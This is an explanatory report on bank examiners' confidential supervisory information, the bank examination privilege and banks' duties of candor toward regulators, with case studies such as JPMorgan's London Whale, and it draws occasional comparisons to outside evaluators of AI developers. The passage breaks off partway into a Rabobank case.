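# Confidential supervisory information and candor: bank examiners, private auditors and AI developers

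## What is confidential supervisory information?

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is the US term for the records that government examiners write and collect while they inspect a bank: examination reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related correspondence. The records belong to the regulator. A bank may hold a copy of its own report, but it generally needs the regulator's permission to show it to anyone outside a short list of insiders and advisers. Regulators defend this secrecy mainly by arguing that it makes banks candid, meaning that banks tell the regulator the whole truth early, including things it did not ask about.

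Four federal agencies do most of the examining. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve examines bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines the other state-chartered banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with consumer law. Each agency has its own secrecy rule and terminology.

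### One examination, from request to report

Suppose a national bank has $4 billion in assets and lends mostly against commercial property. Examiners must fully examine it on site every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small, well capitalized and well managed. Banks of this size became eligible for the longer interval only recently, when Congress raised the ceiling from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets. The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) announced the matching change to the regulators' rules that September.

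An examination starts before any examiner arrives, with a letter asking the bank for documents. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, part of its handbook for examiners, includes a standard letter in an appendix. Typical requests cover board minutes, lists of loans, internal audit reports and lending policies. So the agency begins with papers that the bank made for its own use, which matters later when someone has to decide which papers are secret.

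Examiners then visit the bank. An older edition of the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* defines a full-scope examination as one broad enough to support every rating and a conclusion about the bank's risk profile, and requires examiners to do at least part of the work on site. They pull loan files, check the bank's own grading of its loans and interview the people who made the loans. Suppose they find that a third of the property appraisals in their sample were done before local office prices fell, and they ask the head of lending about it. The head of lending can answer only what was asked, or can add that the worst loans are in a portfolio the examiners didn't sample. The second answer is what this report means by candor, and a document request would not reliably have produced it.

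The examination normally ends in a written report of examination, which goes to the bank's management and board, but supervision continues. The OCC's *Examination Planning and Control*, another older handbook volume, counts follow-up as part of examining. Follow-up means making sure that the bank corrects significant deficiencies and monitoring the bank between visits.

### The rating and the matters requiring attention

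The report carries a grade. Examiners rate six components, whose initials give the system its name, CAMELS:

- capital adequacy (the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses)
- asset quality (roughly, whether borrowers will repay)
- management
- earnings
- liquidity (whether the bank can meet withdrawals)
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a jump in interest rates

They then assign a composite rating to the whole bank. The scale runs from 1, the strongest, to 5, and regulators have used it since 1979, according to Manatt's *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*. The composite is a judgment, not an average of the six component ratings. A poor composite can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums, bring examiners back sooner and hold up a merger.

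On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies coordinate their examination standards, finished the first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating criteria in 30 years. The revision kept the basic structure but tied the ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The council can only recommend changes, and OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

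Along with the grade, examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding that the bank has a deficiency it must fix. For most of their history, MRAs rested on examiners' judgment and agency guidance. A joint OCC and FDIC rule has limited them since November 2, 2026. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. Otherwise, they must show that a practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. They must also show that it has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is reasonably expected to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine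 "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

For the imaginary bank, stale appraisals that hide losses across much of the loan book would plausibly qualify. A badly written appraisal policy, with no apparent losses and no law broken, probably would not. Examiners could still mention the policy as a "supervisory observation", a milder comment that management need not take to the board. This may make banks more candid about weak procedures, because they risk less by volunteering them, but it may also give examiners less leverage to get those procedures fixed.

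### Which records count

*§ 261.2 Definitions*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), gives the Federal Reserve's definition of CSI. CSI is nonpublic information that the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold because it is contained in or related to bank examination reports. It includes whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work, and anything derived from or related to that information. The definition covers information rather than documents, so any passage that would reveal CSI is itself CSI, whoever holds the document.

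The one large exclusion from the definition covers documents that the bank prepared for its own business purposes, as long as they are in the bank's own files and contain no CSI. Copies in the regulator's files are still CSI. A proposed OCC rule (2026) would add a similar exclusion to the agency's own regulations, and it uses a business plan as an example. The plan on the bank's computers is an ordinary business record, while the copy that the bank gave its examiners is CSI.

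On the Federal Reserve's definition, and on the one the OCC has proposed, the imaginary bank's papers would sort out roughly like this:

- The loan list on the bank's own server is not CSI. The copy sent in answer to the request letter is.
- The examination report, the ratings and the MRA about appraisals are CSI everywhere, including in the bank's own filing cabinet.
- Most of the board minutes are not CSI, but the paragraph in which directors discuss their composite rating is.
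- An internal email remarking that the examiners disliked the appraisals is CSI, although no examiner wrote it or ever saw it.
- The plan that the bank draws up to answer the MRA is CSI, because the bank prepared it for the regulator.

The CFPB's definition also covers communications between the agency and the bank (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The OCC treats an examination report as confidential even if the bank no longer exists.

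The protection therefore covers the exchange between bank and examiner but does not change the status of the underlying facts. A bank cannot make a bad loan secret by showing it to the OCC. It also keeps control of its own data when it hands over a copy, so it has one less reason to withhold information.

### Who owns them

The OCC's current rule, as published in the eCFR, covers a broader category called "non-public OCC information". This information "is the property of the Comptroller", and a bank may not disclose it without the agency's prior written permission. The main exception lets a bank share it for business purposes with its own directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and with consultants who have agreed in writing to keep it confidential. A bank that receives a subpoena for the information must notify the OCC immediately so that the agency can intervene. Under the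 rule, anyone who discloses the information without authority may face penalties under the federal statute on theft of government property.

The other agencies reach similar results by different wording. The FDIC generally requires its prior approval, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026), and the CFPB's ban extends to any person in possession of the information, as the eCFR's *Confidential Information* shows. (In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and the OCC both proposed to let banks share more without asking first.)

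As a result, a bank may not reveal its own rating. It cannot advertise a composite rating of 1, or dispute a 4 in the press if it thinks its examiners were wrong. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public, which is part of why changes to the rating criteria matter so much to them.

Because the regulator owns the information, the bank also cannot insist that it stay secret. The OCC may release its information to other people when the Comptroller thinks it necessary or appropriate. The American Bar Association explains that the bank examination privilege, a court-made rule that shields examiners' opinions and recommendations in litigation, also belongs to regulators, not banks. A bank that confides in its examiner therefore relies far more on the agency's policy and good faith than on any right of its own.

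### Britain and the euro area

British law treats confidential supervisory information as something the regulator holds under a duty to the firm, whereas the American rule treats it as the agency's property. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids the regulators, and anyone who gets confidential information from them, to disclose it without the consent of the person who supplied it and of the person it concerns. Other provisions allow exceptions, such as sharing with other authorities, and make a breach a crime. British regulators can also order a review at the bank's expense by a "skilled person", typically a private accounting or consulting firm, which then works under a statutory mandate.

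In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise most of the others. EU law binds the supervisors to professional secrecy. The central bank reviews each large bank every year. It keeps the resulting score confidential but publishes the bank-specific capital requirement that follows from the review. American regulators also publish some results, notably final enforcement orders, but keep the composite rating and ordinary MRAs confidential.

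### Access by contract

The other way to let an outsider see a firm's secrets is by agreement, as with a company's financial auditor. The law may require a listed company to have an audit, but the company hires the accounting firm, and a contract sets the fee and the terms of the work. Outside evaluators of AI systems usually depend even more on agreement, since the law may not require their evaluation at all. Even an embedded evaluator, who works inside an AI company with access to some or all of its internal systems, is there on terms the company accepted.

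| | US bank examination | Contract-bounded access |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | Agreement with the firm |
| Who sets the scope | The agency, within its legal powers | The parties; professional standards add a minimum for financial audits |
| Penalty for lying | Criminal prosecution and enforcement action | Contract remedies, a withheld opinion or a lost evaluator; criminal liability only where a separate law adds it, as for audits of listed companies |
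| Who controls publication | The agency | The contract, which may give the firm a right to redact; a listed company must publish its auditor's opinion |
| Who can end it | Congress; a bank can change its charter and so its examiner, but not escape examination | Either side, on the contract's terms |

The last row probably matters most in a bad year. Examiners spend more time at a bank that is in trouble, but a firm in trouble can let its evaluator's contract expire. Evaluators who want their contracts renewed are aware of this.

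### The candor argument

The basic argument for confidentiality is that a bank knows things about itself that examiners would find slowly or never. If telling the examiner meant telling the public, a bank with bad news would risk losing its customers and perhaps suffering a run, so it would say less and supervision would get worse. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) calls protection from public disclosure "necessary for the candid information exchange" on which supervision rests. In its longer proposal, the OCC adds that examiners would find it harder to give banks meaningful criticism if the criticism might leak and do damage. In the same proposal, the OCC says the present rules put too much weight on confidentiality, so even an agency that relies on the argument does not think it settles how much secrecy is enough.

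The argument that secrecy makes banks candid has an obvious gap, because secrecy protects a bank from the public's reaction but not from the examiner's. The head of lending who mentions the unsampled portfolio may bring the bank another MRA and a worse rating, even if both stay confidential. If banks are candid anyway, the reason might be that examiners can look for themselves and lying is punished, and secrecy might matter less than regulators suppose.

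Bank supervision combines confidentiality with the power to compel disclosure, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. For AI developers, the two can still be separated. A contract can provide confidentiality without a power to compel disclosure, and a statute can compel disclosure with or without confidentiality. A developer holds non-public facts about its models, such as their weights, training records and unfiltered reasoning, and is often the first to know when a system has caused serious harm or come close. Which arrangement would get developers to volunteer more depends on how much of a bank's candor, where it exists, comes from confidentiality and how much from compulsion.

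## Can litigants, journalists or investors obtain examination findings?

Journalists can almost never obtain examination findings. Litigants sometimes can, if a judge decides that their case needs the records badly enough. Investors should learn the facts behind a finding, such as mounting loan losses, but not the finding itself. Different law covers each group, and the protection against litigants is less consistent than a bank would expect from the agencies' secrecy rules.

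### Journalists and the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 8, which is built into the Federal Reserve's definition of CSI, also covers a regulator's operating and condition reports. The banking lawyer Epstein notes in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* that this exemption is stricter than the rule judges apply to litigants, because it has no exception for people with a good reason to see the records and it covers the whole examination, including the facts. The OCC would therefore probably deny a reporter's request for the number of appraisals its examiners sampled, as well as a request for the bank's rating.

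Exemption 8 covers requests from the public, but it does not limit a court's power to order evidence. In 1972 the Supreme Court sent Congress a draft rule of evidence that would have let the government withhold in court whatever it could withhold under FOIA. Congress declined to write any specific privileges into the rules and left judges to develop them case by case.

### Litigants and the bank examination privilege

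In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other side and from outsiders through a process called discovery. A privilege is a legal ground for refusing such a demand. Judges have long treated examiners' reports as privileged, but the modern bank examination privilege comes mostly from 1990s cases.

The leading case is *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (Ginsburg, 1992), which followed a slump in New England property. Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, accused its officers of making falsely optimistic statements about its loans between September 1989 and April 1990. They wanted the examination reports as evidence of what the officers knew, but Fleet, the OCC and the Federal Reserve refused to produce them. A district judge ordered the agencies to produce whatever they had given to Fleet, partly because they had already shared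 it. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency does not lose its privilege over an examination report by showing it to the bank, and told the district judge to weigh the competing interests again. But it upheld another part of the order, which covered the factual portions of examiners' notes of their interviews with Fleet's staff.

The OCC quoted Ginsburg's reasoning at length in its *Non-Party Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Response in Opposition* (2015), a brief in a shareholder suit against Bank of America. Ginsburg relied on the need for candor from both bankers and examiners, and stressed that supervision is a continuous and mostly informal exchange.

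A second case shows how a court and a regulator can place conflicting demands on a bank. Procter & Gamble sued Bankers Trust over two derivative contracts, claiming about $195 million, and demanded the bank's communications with the Federal Reserve about that business. The trial court ordered the bank to produce them and remarked that the bank examination privilege "doesn't exist". Bankers Trust risked criminal penalties for breaking the Federal Reserve's secrecy rules if it obeyed, and contempt of court if it refused. In *Bankers Trust Co., In re* (Brown 1995), the Sixth Circuit vacated the order and sent the case back. It recognized the privilege in terms that cover a bank's responses as well as the agency's opinions and recommendations. It also held that the Federal Reserve had no statutory authority to make a regulation forcing banks to withhold documents from discovery.

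An agency's secrecy rules do not keep a document out of court on their own. In *John W. Pyron v. Svenska Handelsbanken* (1993), the D.C. Circuit told a trial judge not to rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information when deciding what was privileged. Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (II)* (2022) explains that the agency must first identify the documents that contain its opinions, recommendations or conclusions and prove that they do. The litigant must then show "good cause" to override the privilege.

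### Fact or opinion?

The privilege protects examiners' opinions but not purely factual material, and examiners rarely separate the two in their reports. Franklin National Bank was the twentieth largest bank in the United States nine months before it collapsed in 1974. In a November 1973 report, an examiner described its condition as "Extremely poor" and its liquidity as hazardous. The OCC withheld these descriptions as opinion.

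In *In Re Franklin Nat. Bank Securities Lit*, Weinstein (1979) treated an examiner's two-word assessment mostly as fact, because the examiner had studied the books and interviewed the staff, and the words were shorthand for many separate observations. Weinstein ordered the OCC to produce the examination reports but let it withhold the memoranda that officials in Washington had written about them, because the memoranda contained no new facts and were part of the agency's deliberations.

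In the Bank of America suit, the OCC also observed that facts and judgments are entangled in supervisory letters, but it argued that a court should therefore usually let the agency withhold both. The volume of documents probably matters as much as the principle. In an earlier case against Providian, a credit card company, the judge went through 29 pages one by one and released items such as cover pages and examination dates. Bank of America had withheld about 30,000 documents, and the OCC said that picking the facts out of them would be impractical.

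### What counts as good cause

*Franklin* is also the source of the test that courts use to decide whether to override the privilege. Weinstein listed five factors:

1. how relevant the records are
2. whether other evidence is available
3. how serious the litigation and its issues are
4. what role the government plays in the litigation
5. whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future

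In *Franklin*, nearly everything favored disclosure. The main witnesses were invoking their right not to incriminate themselves, so the reports were the best surviving account of the bank's decline. The bank had been closed for five years, so disclosure could not panic its depositors. Some defendants blamed the OCC for negligent supervision, and letting the agency defend itself while withholding the evidence would have been unfair. The bank's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, wanted the reports for their defense, because the firm would look less negligent if examiners had reviewed the same loans and missed the same problems.

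Only the fifth factor concerns candor, and it covers the candor of officials, not of banks. Weinstein separately considered the claim that bankers would tell examiners less, and wrote that the government "exaggerates the danger". He reasoned that disclosure in one unusual case did not mean disclosure in the next. He also thought the OCC had undercut its own argument by moving much of the confidential part of its reports into the open part. None of this is direct evidence of how bankers behave, but the government does not seem to have offered any either.

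Ginsburg's court adopted the five factors in 1992, although it had defended the privilege as a way to protect bankers' openness as much as examiners' frankness. The OCC addressed this gap in 2015 by discussing the fifth factor under a heading about candid communication between banks and regulators. Judges can also consider bankers' openness, since the list of factors is not exhaustive, but the wording doesn't require them to.

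### Where the privilege fails

The bank examination privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank cannot assert it on its own. According to WBK's *Federal Court Overrules Bank’s Objections Based on Bank Examiner Privilege*, a federal court in North Carolina rejected a national bank's attempt to use the privilege against military customers who accused it of overcharging them.

The regulator can also choose when to keep examination reports confidential. In *United States v. Provident National Bank* (1966), the Comptroller persuaded a judge to withhold them from the Justice Department. The judge feared that if such reports circulated freely, banks would become guarded with examiners and the public would misread the reports. Yet the Comptroller had introduced similar reports as evidence in another recent case.

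The OCC's claims of privilege have also varied over time. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp*, a 1985 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Comptroller claimed no privilege over documents that a bank had submitted in its regular examination. By 2015, after reviewing a sample of 40 documents, the OCC was claiming privilege over nearly everything on Bank of America's list. The list included 263 documents from regulators to the bank, 1,052 from the bank to regulators, and 28,715 that had never left the bank or its lawyers and agents. The OCC argued that internal emails and drafts about an examiner's criticism reveal the criticism as surely as the original letter does.

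Judges can override even a privilege that the regulator has properly claimed. The best-known example is a suit by relatives of the victims of a 2006 suicide bombing in Israel, who accused Bank of China of aiding terrorism. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, Judge Shira Scheindlin found in 2013 that the OCC had not clearly asserted the privilege over the bank's internal investigation files. She found good cause to override the privilege for the material it did cover, because the examiners' criticisms might show that the bank knew its controls against terrorist financing were weak. Scheindlin accepted that disclosure could discourage communication between banks and examiners, but reasoned that regulators have limited resources and that private suits might sometimes help their work as much as hinder it.

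The OCC unsuccessfully asked Scheindlin to reconsider. Two years later it called the decision an outlier, which seems fair given the case law. It objected in particular to her remark that the open exchange between banks and regulators was more an ideal than an observed fact. The OCC replied that the daily work of more than 2,500 examiners showed otherwise.

### When state law decides

The bank examination privilege also has a gap in cases brought under state law. Federal courts hear two main kinds of civil case: disputes under federal law, and "diversity" cases, which are disputes under state law between citizens of different states. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, judge-made federal privileges such as this one apply to the first kind, while state privilege law generally governs the second. This is true whether the examiners worked for a federal agency or a state.

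Epstein contrasts two cases from 2015. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a diversity case in Kentucky, an investor wanted the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's examination records. The judge held that the federal privilege did not apply and that Kentucky recognized no equivalent, which left the federal records unprotected. (The agencies asked for reconsideration, but the parties settled and the court vacated the ruling as moot, so it has little weight as precedent.)

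The regulator lost for the opposite reason in *Fisher v. Ocwen Loan Servicing*, a fraud suit under the federal False Claims Act. The plaintiff sought records from West Virginia's bank examiners that state law would have protected. Because the claim was federal, the judge applied the weaker federal privilege and then found good cause to override it.

State laws differ widely. Delaware strictly protects its banking commissioner's supervisory records, Washington allows disclosure of relevant material that a litigant cannot get elsewhere, and Michigan's supreme court has allowed state officials to testify about examinations. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont ordered production in *In re Alan C. Powell and Beth A. Powell* after finding that neither Vermont's statute nor the federal privilege protected the reports.

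Congress could fix this by writing the privilege into statute. A 1999 bill would have done so, and federal and state regulators supported the idea, but the bill stalled, and Epstein could not find the reasons in the legislative record. Epstein also suggests that judges could let the federal privilege prevail over state law because bank supervision is a uniquely federal interest. That argument has some force when the records belong to a federal agency, but it fits poorly with the text of Rule 501.

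### Legal advice shown to examiners

Banks also keep their lawyers' advice confidential. A client who shows such advice to an outsider usually loses, or "waives", the attorney-client privilege. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes the risk that a bank could be unable to withhold a legal memo from private litigants after showing it to the OCC.

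Congress dealt with this in 2006 through a provision known by its place in the US Code, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). A bank that gives privileged material to its regulator in the course of supervision no longer waives the privilege as to anyone else. The provision creates no new privilege, so a document that was never privileged gains nothing from it. (A bank that shows the same memo to its private auditor cannot rely on section 1828(x).)

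Whether examiners can demand the legal advice is a separate, unsettled question. The OCC has argued since at least 1991 that they can, because its statutory power to examine "all the affairs of the bank" has no exception for legal advice. The FDIC, the CFPB and the Federal Reserve have taken similar positions, although the Federal Reserve conceded in 1997 that courts would have to decide whether its examination power overrides a bank's privileges.

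Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, in *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, argue that the agencies are wrong. They cite a long line of Supreme Court cases holding that Congress must speak clearly to displace a common-law right, and the examination statutes do not mention attorney-client privilege. They add that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigate companies without demanding that they waive the privilege. Clients who expect a regulator to read their lawyers' advice may ask for less of it, or ask only by telephone. The firms advise banks and so have an interest in the answer, but their point about the statutory wording is strong.

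The agencies have won at least one related case. American Banker reported that the Ninth Circuit let the OCC see a California bank's legal bills in a dispute over whether the bank had improperly paid its chairman's personal legal expenses. But bills usually reveal much less than legal advice does, so the ruling leaves most of the argument open.

Before section 1828(x), the OCC argued that banks did not waive privilege by giving it legal advice, because the agency had compelled them to hand it over. On that theory, a bank that volunteered a memo could be worse off than one that waited for an examiner to demand it. Section 1828(x) removes this disadvantage by preserving privilege whether or not the bank had a choice.

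### Suspicious activity reports

Congress has created a much stronger privilege for suspicious activity reports (SARs), which banks must file with the government when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. Federal law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a SAR, and regulations extend the secrecy to any information that would reveal that one exists. Courts treat the resulting privilege as unqualified, so a litigant cannot overcome it by showing good cause. Epstein explains that because the privilege comes from a statute, federal judges apply it in diversity cases and state courts respect it too.

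Even the secrecy of suspicious activity reports (SARs) covers only the report, not the underlying events. A litigant who cannot learn whether a bank filed a SAR can still ask for the account statements and transfer records that might have prompted one. Unlike the bank examination privilege, SAR secrecy exists partly to avoid warning suspects. Banks must also file SARs, so the system is a weak test of whether secrecy alone produces candor.

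### What a listed bank must tell investors

A bank with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts, and securities law forbids it from making materially misleading statements. SEC rules also require it to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. None of these duties has an exception for facts that an examiner pointed out.

If examiners convince a bank that its property loans are worse than it thought, the bank must correct its accounts and may have to explain why losses are rising. It generally may not disclose that examiners prompted the correction or that it has received an MRA. If it has been telling investors that its appraisal procedures are sound and examiners send it contrary evidence, it must drop the statement or describe the weakness in its own words, even though the examiners' letter is confidential.

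The arrangement works fairly well for investors who need only the facts. In the Fleet case, the holding company eventually reported that its nonperforming loans and leases had more than doubled in one quarter. The shareholders alleged that its officers had known, or should have known, much earlier.

Secrecy causes more trouble when a suit depends on what officers knew. The OCC argued in 2015 that plaintiffs could work this out from a bank's own business records. Bank of America had already produced over 8 million pages, 20 people had given depositions, and the plaintiffs had everything the bank gave the SEC. The OCC also quoted the *Providian* court's view that the policy behind securities disclosure does not automatically defeat the privilege. The argument about business records is reasonable when the bank's staff spotted the problem themselves. But if the only clear warning came from an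 examiner, the examiner's letter may be the best proof that the officers were warned. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in *Pyron* that an examination report may have no satisfactory substitute.

The SEC is better placed than investors to obtain examination findings, because bank regulators can choose to share them with it. In the D.C. Circuit case *Bank of America Nat. Trust & Sav. Ass'n v. Douglas* (1939), the Treasury agreed to let the SEC use examination information about a bank officially and publicly, and the SEC then ordered a public hearing.

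### Three papers from one bank

Suppose the imaginary bank with the stale appraisals is publicly traded. Its lawyer writes a memo on whether the appraisals broke federal rules. The bank gives its examiners the memo and the file on its largest office loan, and the examiners criticize the appraisals in an MRA. A year later the loan defaults, the share price drops, and several people want to see all three documents.

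| Who is asking | Lawyer's memo | Loan file | Examiners' criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter, using FOIA | No | No | No |
| Shareholders suing under federal securities law | No; section 1828(x) prevents waiver | Yes, from the bank's own files | Only if the OCC does not assert the privilege, or the judge finds good cause |
| A former business partner suing under state law in federal court | Probably not; state privilege law applies, and showing the memo to examiners still waives nothing | Yes, from the bank's own files | Depends on the state |
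| Investors reading the annual report | No | Not the file, but the effect of the loan on losses and reserves | No |

The shareholders have a fair argument for good cause. The MRA is highly relevant because it shows that management knew about the appraisals before investors did. Their argument is weaker because the government has no stake in the suit and the bank's emails about its property loans may prove the same thing. A judge would probably read the MRA in private before deciding. The shareholders cannot get the lawyer's memo by showing need, because attorney-client privilege has no exception for need.

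The head of lending told the examiners that the worst loans were in a portfolio they had not sampled. That remark may not appear in any of these papers, only in an examiner's interview notes. Under Ginsburg's ruling, shareholders could obtain the factual portions of such notes, and a statement about where the bad loans are looks like a fact. The OCC could reply that the privilege also covers what banks tell examiners in response to their concerns, and some courts have accepted that. During the interview, the head of lending can't know which view a future judge will take. The volunteered remark may get less protection than the opinion of the portfolio that the examiner formed because of it.

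## What must a bank tell its examiners, and what happens when it does not?

An American bank must answer its examiners' questions, and nobody at the bank may lie to them or obstruct their work. No general American rule requires the bank to volunteer bad news, but British rules do. A head of lending who knows that the worst loans are in a portfolio the examiners did not sample could therefore usually keep quiet about them in New York, but not in London.

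### Answering, and not lying

The duty to answer follows from the examiners' powers. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. 12 U.S.C. 1820(d) sets the schedule for on-site examinations, so a bank can't put the questions off for long. An officer who refuses to answer risks a fine or a ban from banking.

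Three criminal statutes deal with deceit:

- 18 U.S.C. 1001 covers anyone who knowingly and willfully lies to a federal agency about something material, or hides a material fact by a trick or scheme. The usual maximum is five years in prison.
- 18 U.S.C. 1007 covers knowingly false statements meant to influence the FDIC. The maximum is 30 years and a $1 million fine.
- 18 U.S.C. 1517, which Congress added in 1990, covers anyone who "corruptly obstructs" an examination of a financial institution or tries to. The maximum is again five years, as Justia's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023) shows.

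Silence mostly falls outside these statutes, because courts generally treat it as criminal concealment only if some other law required the person to speak. The head of lending commits no crime by answering the question about appraisals and stopping there. Adding that the rest of the loans are fine would probably violate section 1001, and deleting the list of bad loans before the examiners come back would probably violate section 1517. (Some AI laws also punish developers for false statements to the government.)

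American law requires banks to report some things without being asked, including quarterly financial reports and suspicious activity reports. A rule the agencies issued in 2021 also gives banks 36 hours to report a serious computer-security incident. A bank can easily tell whether such a rule applies to it, but each rule covers only a kind of bad news that someone anticipated.

### Britain's duty to volunteer

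Britain's two main bank regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which oversees banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees their conduct. The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively. The firm must also disclose anything about its business that they "would reasonably expect notice" of, according to the notes to the FCA's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. fined £137,610,000 for serious failings*. The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 imposes nearly the same requirements. Separate conduct rules put similar duties on individual bankers, and it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead either regulator.

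A bank must tell its examiners what the regulator would expect to hear, whether or not the bank considers it important or an examiner asks about it. For example, if a portfolio that the examiners did not sample had large losses, the bank would have to mention them. Because this standard is vague, a bank must guess what its regulator would want to know, and the regulator judges that guess after seeing how things turned out.

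### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office had built the position in London, using part of the roughly $350 billion in surplus deposits it managed. Competitors nicknamed the trader behind the position the London Whale because his trades were so large.

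The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on nearly 90,000 documents, including confidential letters from the OCC, the bank's main regulator. Outsiders rarely see in such detail what a bank told its examiners and when.

The bank approved the derivatives portfolio in 2006 but did not name it in the portfolio lists it gave the OCC from 2007 on. Examiners first saw the name in a routine risk report on January 27, 2012. They had come close to discovering the portfolio in December 2010, when they issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) that told the investment office to document its decisions. Ina Drew, who ran the office, complained that the OCC was trying to "destroy" the bank's business. Her written reply promised better records for one group of investments but did not mention the group that contained the derivatives. The OCC didn't notice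 the omission, which Drew later said was unintentional.

On January 31, 2012, the investment office's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told examiners that its trading book was shrinking. Over the first quarter, the face value of the derivatives portfolio tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Wilmot explained that he had meant risk-weighted assets, a measure that regulators use to set capital requirements. Traders had proposed to reduce that measure by buying more derivatives to offset the ones they held. So Wilmot may have given a defensible answer that still left the examiners believing the opposite of the truth. A false-statement statute is poorly suited to this kind of answer, whereas a duty of openness would require the bank to correct the examiners' impression.

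The bank then did not send the OCC the office's monthly valuation reports for February and March, and for four months it did not send a new management report that would have covered the office's performance. The OCC noticed that the valuation reports were missing only after newspapers wrote about the trades on April 6. The bank sent them the same day the OCC asked for them.

The bank spent the next two weeks reassuring its regulators. On April 16 it told them that the portfolio had lost $580 million in the first quarter. Its own records showed $719 million for the quarter, and $1.25 billion by the time of the briefing. The OCC considered the matter closed by April 23. Its examiners had the right to see everything at the bank, but they learned of the problem only on May 4, when two executives telephoned the OCC's chief examiner there to report losses of about $1.6 billion. Internal records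 showed $2.3 billion. Six days later the bank announced a $2 billion loss to the public.

The bank's figures were wrong because traders had been overvaluing their positions to hide losses from senior managers. When an examiner asked about this on May 9, the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, denied it. In July the bank admitted the overvaluation and cut its reported first-quarter revenue from the portfolio by $660 million. One examiner told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank had "lied to" and "deceived" the OCC. But the subcommittee allowed that Hogan may have been sincere, and the OCC's internal reviewers concluded that the bank had not set out to mislead its regulator with the false figures.

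The OCC also ignored much of what the bank did disclose. In the first half of 2011 the bank reported that the investment office had broken its stress limits eight times. In early 2012 it reported, on time, that the derivatives portfolio had broken all five of its risk limits. By April the portfolio had been over one of them for 71 days and exceeded it by 1,074%. The Senate investigators found no evidence that anyone at the OCC had analyzed these reports as they came in. When an examiner finally asked about the breaches on April 19, a risk officer replied that the bank was working on a more "sensible" limit, and the OCC dropped the matter.

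Four regulators fined JPMorgan a total of about $920 million in September 2013. The largest penalty, $300 million, came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Its announcement (OCC, 2013) lists weak oversight, risk management, pricing, modeling and auditing, but does not list the withholding of information. The OCC had dealt with the withholding in a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which the public knows about only because the Senate published an account of it.

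The FCA treated the lack of openness as an offense in itself. It fined the bank £137.6 million, partly for breaching Principle 11 by concealing the extent of its losses. It also fined the London executive Achilles Macris £792,900, in a case that shows how far the British duty goes. At a meeting with the regulator on March 28, 2012, the bank disclosed that the portfolio had lost $200 million and had been hard to rebalance, but said it was now balanced. Macris knew that traders were under orders to stop trading, and had asked for daily risk reports and outside help. On a call on April 10, he let the regulator believe that nothing material had changed, though he knew the losses had grown. The FCA said even a general indication of concern would have been enough to prompt questions. Macris could probably have said as little to the OCC without breaking any general American rule, provided nothing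 he said was false.

### Rabobank and the consultant's reports

Rabobank N.A., the Californian subsidiary of a Dutch bank, broke both American duties. Its branches near the Mexican border took in large amounts of cash, some of it probably from drug trafficking, and its program for detecting money laundering was poor. Staff could put a customer on a "Verified List" and then no longer had to review that customer's transactions, even when the bank's software flagged them. The list grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012.

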